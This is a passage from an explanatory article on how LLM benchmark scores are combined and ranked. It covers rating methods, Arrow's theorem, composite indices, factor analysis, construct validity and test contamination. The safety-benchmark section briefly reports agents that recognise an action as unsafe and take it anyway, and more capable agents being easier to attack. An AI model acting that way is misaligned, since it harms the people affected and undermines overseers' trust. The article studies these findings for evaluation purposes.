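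To give each scenario a similar influence, a tester can rescale its scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The endpoints depend on which models took part, so, as with win rates, adding models can reverse the order of two others. In the invented example, A leads B by 0.67 to 0.33 when only those two are compared, but B leads by 0.97 to 0.67 once C and D join. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences. If every model scores between 96% and 97% on a scenario, chance differences count as much as a 40-point gap on another scenario. Fixed endpoints, such as random guessing and a perfect score, avoid both problems but let the scenarios with the widest spread dominate again.

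### Bradley–Terry ratings

Some evaluations produce no scores, only choices between two answers. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read the answers of two models side by side and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a rating $R$ for each model. It assumes that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

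$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 200 points above should win about 76%. Apart from the scale, the formula for these win rates is the Rasch formula, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty.

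Bradley–Terry ratings account for opponents' strength, so they can compare models that have never been compared directly. But if every pair has been compared equally often, as in a complete score matrix, the ratings rank the models in the same order as their win rates. In the invented example, A leads B by 120 points at first and trails by about 77 after C and D are added.

A single rating also can't describe a model whose strength depends on the opponent or the kind of prompt. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings will fit the votes.

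### Item response models

Item response models, which Truong and colleagues applied to single questions, also work for whole benchmarks. They are useful when many results are missing. A typical version predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability $\theta$, the benchmark's difficulty $b$ and its discrimination $a$, which is how sharply scores rise with ability:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

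If $a$ is 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. Suppose one model took only the easier benchmark and scored 88%, and another took only the harder one and scored 27%. The formula gives them the same ability, even though their averages are 61 points apart. This works only if enough other models took both benchmarks to show how much harder one is than the other.

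The formula assumes that a more able model is better at everything. A model that excels at law and fails at mathematics gets an ability estimate somewhere in between, which predicts neither result well. This matters less when scores on different benchmarks closely rise and fall together.

### Arrow's theorem

Problems like these are familiar from the theory of voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property one would want. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

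- The rule gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always determines the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two models.

Mean win rate violates the last condition. A majority vote satisfies it, because A ranks above B whenever A beats B on more tasks than B beats A, regardless of how other models score. But majorities can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and then there is no consistent ranking.

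Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as voters and give an example of a cycle from MMLU's formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but that count is less worrying given that 23 models form 1,771 groups of three to search in each subject. The example also depends on answer length, where GPT-3.5 beat Qwen1.5 by one byte to two, a difference no user would care about.

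*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules from voting theory as alternatives to the plain average. Any rule that uses only rankings must violate at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, so choosing a rule involves deciding which conditions to give up.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not make every overall ranking arbitrary. An average also uses the size of the gaps. Suppose B had scored 51 on scenario 3 instead of 75. Each scenario would still order A and B as before, but A would now have the higher average, 70.0 to 69.7. The average therefore breaks the last condition as well. That seems reasonable here, since a lead of 25 points should count for more than a lead of one. But someone has to decide whether a point on one scenario is worth the same as a point on another.

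Arrow's theorem also requires a rule that can handle every possible combination of rankings. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem directly to HELM. Gordienko and colleagues correctly object that real benchmarks produce only some of these combinations, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They also describe patterns of results for which majority votes never form a cycle.

In one such pattern, the models can be lined up so that scores on every metric rise steadily to a single peak and then fall steadily. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics each. The pattern held for all 57 MMLU subjects in only 1,426 of these 3,486 cases, so a suite's makers would have to check for it before relying on majority votes.

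### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't tell us how unstable real rankings are. Zhang and Hardt measured this for seven benchmarks that rank models by average score and eleven rankings that use win rates, including three from HELM. They compared two properties:

- **Diversity** is 0 if all the tasks rank the models in the same order and close to 1 if the tasks' rankings look unrelated.
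- **Sensitivity** is the largest change in the overall ranking that they could cause with a change that should not matter. One of their measures is the share of model pairs that swap places.

For win rates, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of each leaderboard and searched for the additions that would most disturb its order. In over half of the eleven rankings, at least one model moved by half the ranking's length or more.

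For averages, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that swapped places in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

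The benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96 for the averages and 0.61 for the win rates.

For averages, this is largely to be expected, because the choice of weights affects the ranking only when the tasks order the models differently. The figures also describe a worst case, in which Zhang and Hardt could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. A milder test is more informative, because two sensible people could easily disagree about whether to halve a task's weight. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of every task's answers, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still swapped places, and one model moved by 45% of the table's length.

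Dropping the tasks that rank models differently from the rest is an easy way to make a suite more stable, but it would defeat the purpose of holistic evaluation, because those tasks show where the models differ.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Many people now compare models by indices that combine the results of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the best known. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the components of version 5.0.1, which was current in late November 2026:

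| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
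| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Three of the tests, with 176 items in total, make up 35% of the index. A single CritPt problem carries as much weight as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. If we treat the items as random samples, the choice of items in these three tests alone could give a model's total a margin of error of up to about 2.6 points. Comparisons between two models are more precise because all models answer the same items, but a lead of one point still means little. Artificial Analysis runs these three tests three or five times per model,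 which reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of items.

AA-Briefcase doesn't have an ordinary score. Judges check each submission against a list of criteria and compare it with other models' submissions, and the company combines the results into an Elo rating. It converts the rating into a score with fixed endpoints:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

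The score can't go below 0 or above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which gives a score of 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to its index. When Artificial Analysis adds any other model, it freezes the rating used in that model's index, so models added later don't change the totals of older ones. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the ratings the company displays can still change, so the category scores may no longer average out to the official total.

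Raschka's example also shows that a total can hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but it scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

The index tests models mainly on English text. Artificial Analysis runs separate evaluations for other languages, images and speech. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which has a weight of 5%, is the closest the index comes to the properties other than accuracy that HELM measured in 2022. The index has no component for translation, fairness, bias or toxicity, and cost and speed don't affect the total. Artificial Analysis describes the index as the most useful overall comparison available, but its method page includes no evidence for that, such as data showing that the index predicts users' satisfaction better than its rivals do.

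Totals from different versions are not comparable. The Decoder reported that the highest score was 50 in version 4.0, compared with 73 in the previous version. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported slightly higher scores after a smaller update, which upgraded the models that grade the answers. For comparisons over time, the company has a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response estimate of general capability.

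### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index also uses an item response approach. According to *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), it estimates the models' capabilities together with the difficulty and discrimination of the benchmarks. It can use an incomplete table of scores, including scores reported by other organisations. Each benchmark's influence comes from the fit rather than from hand-set weights, and depends mostly on how sharply its scores separate models near its level of difficulty.

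This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which is useful for studying the history of the field. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The index comes with confidence limits, but these can't show whether a single scale is a good summary of a model's abilities. It also measures only capability, so it leaves out a model's cost, speed and safety.

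### Redundant benchmarks

Anyone who combines benchmarks also has to deal with near-duplicates. If a suite has one mathematics test and one law test, each makes up half of a plain average. Adding a second mathematics test raises the share of mathematics to two thirds, even if nobody considers it more important than before. HELM's many question-answering scenarios similarly increased the weight of question answering in 2022.

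Lin and Lin propose to keep all the tests but share the weight among similar ones. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the distance $d_{ij}$ between two lists shows how different the descriptions are. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The weight of benchmark $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

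The sum includes the benchmark itself, so a benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1, and two with identical descriptions get ½ each. The two mathematics tests together would therefore count as much as the law test. Lin and Lin combine these weights with an item response model, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and most scores are missing.

They tested the method on 5,371 developer-reported scores, which fill 10.3% of the model-by-benchmark table for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Adding complete copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 places under equal weights.

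The method can give a subject too little weight when models report different benchmarks. Suppose four similar mathematics tests have a weight of ¼ each. Mathematics counts fully in the rating of a model with results on all four, but only a quarter as much for a model with results on one. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it reports.

Another experiment tested how well the overall ranking predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the average correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The new weights had no clear advantage over equal weights.

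The weights thus protect a ranking against duplicates, but there is no evidence that they make it more accurate. Exact copies are also the easiest duplicates to detect. If two benchmarks have similar descriptions but measure different things, the method gives both too little weight.

### Weights chosen by the user

The remaining option is to let users set the weights $w_k$ themselves and rank the models by

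$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k w_k \, s_{ik}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Trying different weights also shows how secure a lead is. In the invented example, A beats B only if scenario 3 has a weight below about 4%, so A is the better choice for someone who never needs that task and B is better for nearly everyone else.

In 2021, Dynaboard let users adjust how much each metric counted. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the prompts behind Arena's ranking. It analyses 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. A program grouped the prompts into 400 clusters by topic, a language model sorted the clusters into 53 broader categories and 8 main ones, and the researchers then corrected the categories by hand.

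About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the general ranking gives a lot of weight to developers' preferences. Rankings varied between topics, and a novelist or a travel agent might need a different model. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. These votes are mostly noise, but they make up only about 1% of the total, so the emphasis on programming matters more.

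Jung and colleagues then built a web page on which users choose the kinds of prompt they care about, set their importance and see how the ranking changes. After ten people tried it, the researchers concluded that it made the leaderboard more transparent and helped people judge models for their own purposes. The study was too small and informal to show whether users chose better models. Narrow categories contain fewer votes, so a personal ranking has wider margins of error than the general one. Reweighting also cannot correct for prompts that Arena's visitors never type, or for developers who tune their models to please voters.

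An organisation can also set the weights for its whole industry. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does this for banking at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities, such as processing information, and combines these into scores for 38 areas of banking. Within each activity, models gain or lose Elo points by comparing their scores on each benchmark, and the benchmark's weight determines how many points are at stake:

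$$w = \text{discrimination} \times \text{coverage} \times \text{recency}$$

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is higher if the newest models have been tested. All three range from 0 to 1. Saturated benchmarks lose influence automatically because the top models' scores on them are close together.

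Because the formula multiplies its factors, one low value can make a benchmark nearly irrelevant. In Hudson's example, a test with a discrimination of 0.9, a coverage of 0.2 and a recency of 0.3 has a weight of only 0.054. A specialised test of compliance rules would probably have low coverage, because few developers report results on it. Hudson acknowledges this limitation, which is serious for a bank because the formula gives more weight to the tests developers like to publish than to those closest to the bank's own work.

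## How much independent information a broad suite contains

If scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, a buyer may learn nearly as much from one score as from forty. HELM's accuracy, robustness and fairness scores were closely correlated in 2022, and scores on different benchmarks also tend to be correlated. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

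If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. Some of these reversals are due to chance, and some may reflect real differences in ability.

### Factor analysis in a small example

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether results on many tests reflect a few underlying abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. To show how the method works, the table gives the correlations between six of those tasks. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, HellaSwag and NarrativeQA test the understanding of short texts and stories, and ICE and TwitterAAE test how well a model predicts text in international English and in tweets, respectively.

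| | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | NarrativeQA | ICE | TwitterAAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MATH | | 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| HellaSwag | | | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| NarrativeQA | | | | 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| ICE | | | | | 1 | 0.92 |
| TwitterAAE | | | | | | 1 |

The tasks fall into three pairs, with correlations of at least 0.92 within each pair and at most 0.73 between pairs. Factor analysis treats a model's score $x_i$ on task $i$ as a weighted sum of a few abilities $f$, called factors, plus an error $e_i$ that affects only that task:

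$$x_i = \ell_{i1} f_1 + \ell_{i2} f_2 + \dots + e_i$$

The weights $\ell$, called loadings, measure how much the task depends on each factor. Software searches for loadings that reproduce the correlations with as few factors as possible.

If there were only one factor, the correlation between two tasks would be the product of their loadings, and no loading could exceed 1. GSM8K and MATH correlate at 0.96, so each would need a loading of at least 0.96. HellaSwag and NarrativeQA correlate at 0.97, so each would need at least 0.97. GSM8K and HellaSwag would then have a correlation of at least 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.93. Their actual correlation is 0.50, so one factor can't explain the table.

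A single total would still seem to summarize these six scores well. The first principal component, the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models, accounts for about 65% of their variance. But a suite may measure three clearly different abilities even when one dimension explains two thirds of the variance.

### Three factors in HELM, one in a larger sample

The average correlation between pairs of the 27 tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. Burnell and colleagues interpret the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best at predicting text but mediocre at the other two. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse.

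The evidence for exactly these three factors is weak. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and 17 of them came from OpenAI or Cohere, often as different sizes or versions of one model. Burnell and colleagues call the statistical fit somewhat poor, although a second method, better suited to small samples, also produced three factors from the same data. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored above 3 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. Toxicity detection also has a high loading on this factor, so the factor may partly reflect whatever those two models happened to do well.

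Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They took 3,862 from Hugging Face's leaderboard, removed near-copies and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They expected four groups of abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but the data did not fit that structure. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the knowledge and reading tests shared a second, weaker factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests.

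Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, and none measured text prediction, the ability least correlated with reasoning in HELM. They acknowledge that this narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor. The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on which tests it includes.

Low correlations can mislead as well. The lowest in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions, both from MMLU's elementary mathematics. The sets had only 51 and 41 questions, so chance alone could have lowered the correlation a good deal.

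### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the main dimension is removed. It uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the component works much like an average.

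Models scored high on the second component if they did well at multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, now old, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than one from random data would be, and the remaining components looked like noise. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from each model's five nearest neighbours, which may have hidden some real exceptions.

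Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives results on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want every ability and developers work on them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

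It matters to suite designers whether scores move together only on the abilities that developers work on. If they do, a model could still do badly at a task that nobody had thought to train for.

### Why the correlations overstate the overlap

Most of these studies mix weak and strong models, which raises the correlations. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general strength plus a part specific to that test. If general strength has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ across the models and each specific part one of $\sigma_s$, the correlation between the tests is

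$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

With a $\sigma_g$ of 15 points and a $\sigma_s$ of 5, the correlation between two tests is 0.90. In a shortlist of similar models, where the $\sigma_g$ for general strength is only 3 points and $\sigma_s$ is still 5, the correlation falls to 0.26. Buyers usually choose from such a shortlist, so a second test adds much more information than the correlation over all models would suggest.

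Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that current models perform differently on Time Horizons and FrontierMath, even though scores on the two are highly correlated.

Shared formats also push correlations up. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as a reasoning test and WinoGrande as a reading test, yet scores on the two correlated at 0.95. In both, the model picks the option that best completes a text. Eleven of the 12 tests in their study were multiple choice. HELM's experiments with HellaSwag showed that some models score poorly with a particular layout of the answer options. Such a model can lose points on every test that uses that layout, whatever the subject.

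Factor analysis also cannot find an ability that no test in the data requires, such as writing poetry or novels, which Burnell and colleagues mention. They suggest that a few well-chosen tasks could replace much of HELM, but they also point out that the suite may have measured only three broad abilities because of the tasks its makers chose. Cutting the suite to match those three factors would still leave out any ability that the original tasks missed.

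### Construct validity

Correlations can also help establish construct validity, meaning how well a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics tests to illustrate two requirements. MATH and FrontierMath should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all tests agree equally well with each other, there is no evidence that "mathematical reasoning" is anything more than general performance. Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them satisfy the second requirement only narrowly.

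Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, tried to separate models' abilities from the distorting effects of model size and errors in the tests. The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection from BIG-bench that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the overlap between tasks, but much of it remains.

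Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two steps. A model's ability $f_k$ depends on its number of parameters $n$ (the adjustable values that training sets), and its score on each task depends on its abilities:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + \varepsilon_k, \qquad x_i = \sum_k \ell_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is how far the model's ability lies above or below what its size predicts, and $e_i$ accounts for quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out the effect of size, while a rival method by Ruan and colleagues, based on principal components, has no error term.

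Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, from random guessing up towards 100%. For a raw accuracy $b$ and a guessing rate $c$, the transformed score is, apart from scaling,

$$x = \log \frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first relates mainly to counting and simple parsing, the second to reasoning and to nuances such as sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was a stand-in for model size.

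The results don't support that conclusion well, because the comparison both transforms the scores and adds a term for size. Kearns also ran a version with the transformed scores but no term for size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor. Adding size made little difference to the pattern, though it did improve two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

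Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task left out of the analysis, using the lowest 80% of scores on that task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods predicted much better than size alone, which is good evidence that a few ability scores can help predict results on new tasks, at least when the new task is another multiple-choice puzzle from the same collection.

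### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. After a search by keyword and a first screening by a language model, 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. The main counts were:

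- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 12.3% took all their test items from whatever data was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty.
- 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject.

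Convenient data can distort what a test measures. The AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

A test may also require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. GSM8K is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a model can fail by misreading the word problem or multiplying incorrectly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 37, which the scoring software then calculates. They also recommend measuring each component of an ability separately, keeping some test items private and analysing the errors models make.

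The percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that buyers now rely on.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Construct validity matters especially for safety, because a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking in capability, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

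| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, enough information | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, too little information | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
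| HarmBench, three kinds of attack | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. The share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues count GPQA as one because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than their supervisors. HELM Capabilities uses the same questions to test reasoning.

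More capable models do better on the half of BBQ where the question contains the answer, which mostly tests reading. They tend to do slightly worse on the other half, where it doesn't. HELM Safety reports a single BBQ score for both halves, so this difference isn't visible.

How closely calibration tracks accuracy depends on the formula used to measure it. On MMLU, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, roughly $p(1-p)$ for a model that is right with probability $p$. This term is 0.09 for a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and 0.24 for one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated,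 but the more accurate one gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

A test that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, because some safety problems may shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept this and argue that researchers should then work on problems that will persist. A test that correlates negatively with capability isn't independent of it either. Capability predicts WMDP scores about as well as it predicts ETHICS scores, but in the opposite direction. WMDP adds information mainly when a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from an otherwise capable model.

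Later work supports the view that safety is harder to summarise than capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but correlations between tests that shared the label refusal, safety detection or bias were often close to zero or negative. These results don't necessarily mean that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties, but one bias score can't stand in for another.

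The link between safety and capability is still unclear for agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which a test of moral knowledge such as ETHICS would not detect.

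*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such findings depend on the models in the sample. On tests of misalignment, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.45 for the first 21 models but −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Among models from the same company, it averaged close to zero. Models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA also differed in safety, so a buyer can't use a capability score to decide which of them is safer.

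## Contamination and tuning to the leaderboard

These comparisons are valid only if a higher score means more ability. That becomes less likely once scores affect sales and reputations, because developers then have a reason to raise them by whatever means work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

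A model's score can rise without the ability it stands for in three ways:

- The model has trained on the test items or close copies of them, which is contamination.
- The developer has tested many versions of the model and published only the best result.
- The developer has tuned the model to whatever the grader rewards, whether the grader is a crowd of voters or a program.

These need different remedies. New questions, for example, do nothing about selective publication.

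### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are also published, so contamination can easily happen by accident. This is hard to check because few developers release their training data. In 2022 Liang and colleagues could do little more than list the evidence others had reported.

Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its training data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and 1% of the rest. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and one training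 document contains such a function in different code.

The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching text. None of the filters the researchers reproduced, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

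The 100% figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds, because flattening a list is a standard exercise and a model that has learned it from ordinary code has learned some programming. A more worrying result came when the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen, but did not rise on a related test of detective stories. The model seems to have learned how to answer MuSR questions rather than how to reason about stories, although it scored so close to guessing on the related test that a small improvement might not have shown.

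Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, the natural rate the researchers estimated. They had found no duplicates of MuSR itself in Olmo's data, so the result shows how much light contamination can add to a score but doesn't measure how much it has added to Olmo's. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a machine translation study in which contamination inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

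### Does breadth protect a suite?

A broad suite limits how much a single leaked test can raise a model's average. If a model would score 60% on each of ten scenarios and a leak raises one of those scores to 100%, its average rises only to 64%. But four points can still be enough to pass several other models, and the tests in a public suite can all leak together.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained six small models directly on HELM Lite's test sets. The models came from the older BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, and all had fewer than 250 million parameters. After training on MMLU alone, a BART model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on it, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard in May 2025. The BART model scored below 3% on the other nine scenarios.

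They then trained each model on nine scenarios and tested it on all ten. The table shows results for the same BART model. The "seen" scores come from the run that left out OpenBookQA, and each scenario's "unseen" score comes from the run that left it out.

| Scenario | Best model on the leaderboard | BART, seen | BART, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 | 88.5 | 8.8 |
| MedQA | 86.3 | 86.5 | 0.4 |
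| LegalBench | 75.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 80.4 | 97.8 | 0.1 |
| WMT14 (translation) | 26.2 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| MATH | 92.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
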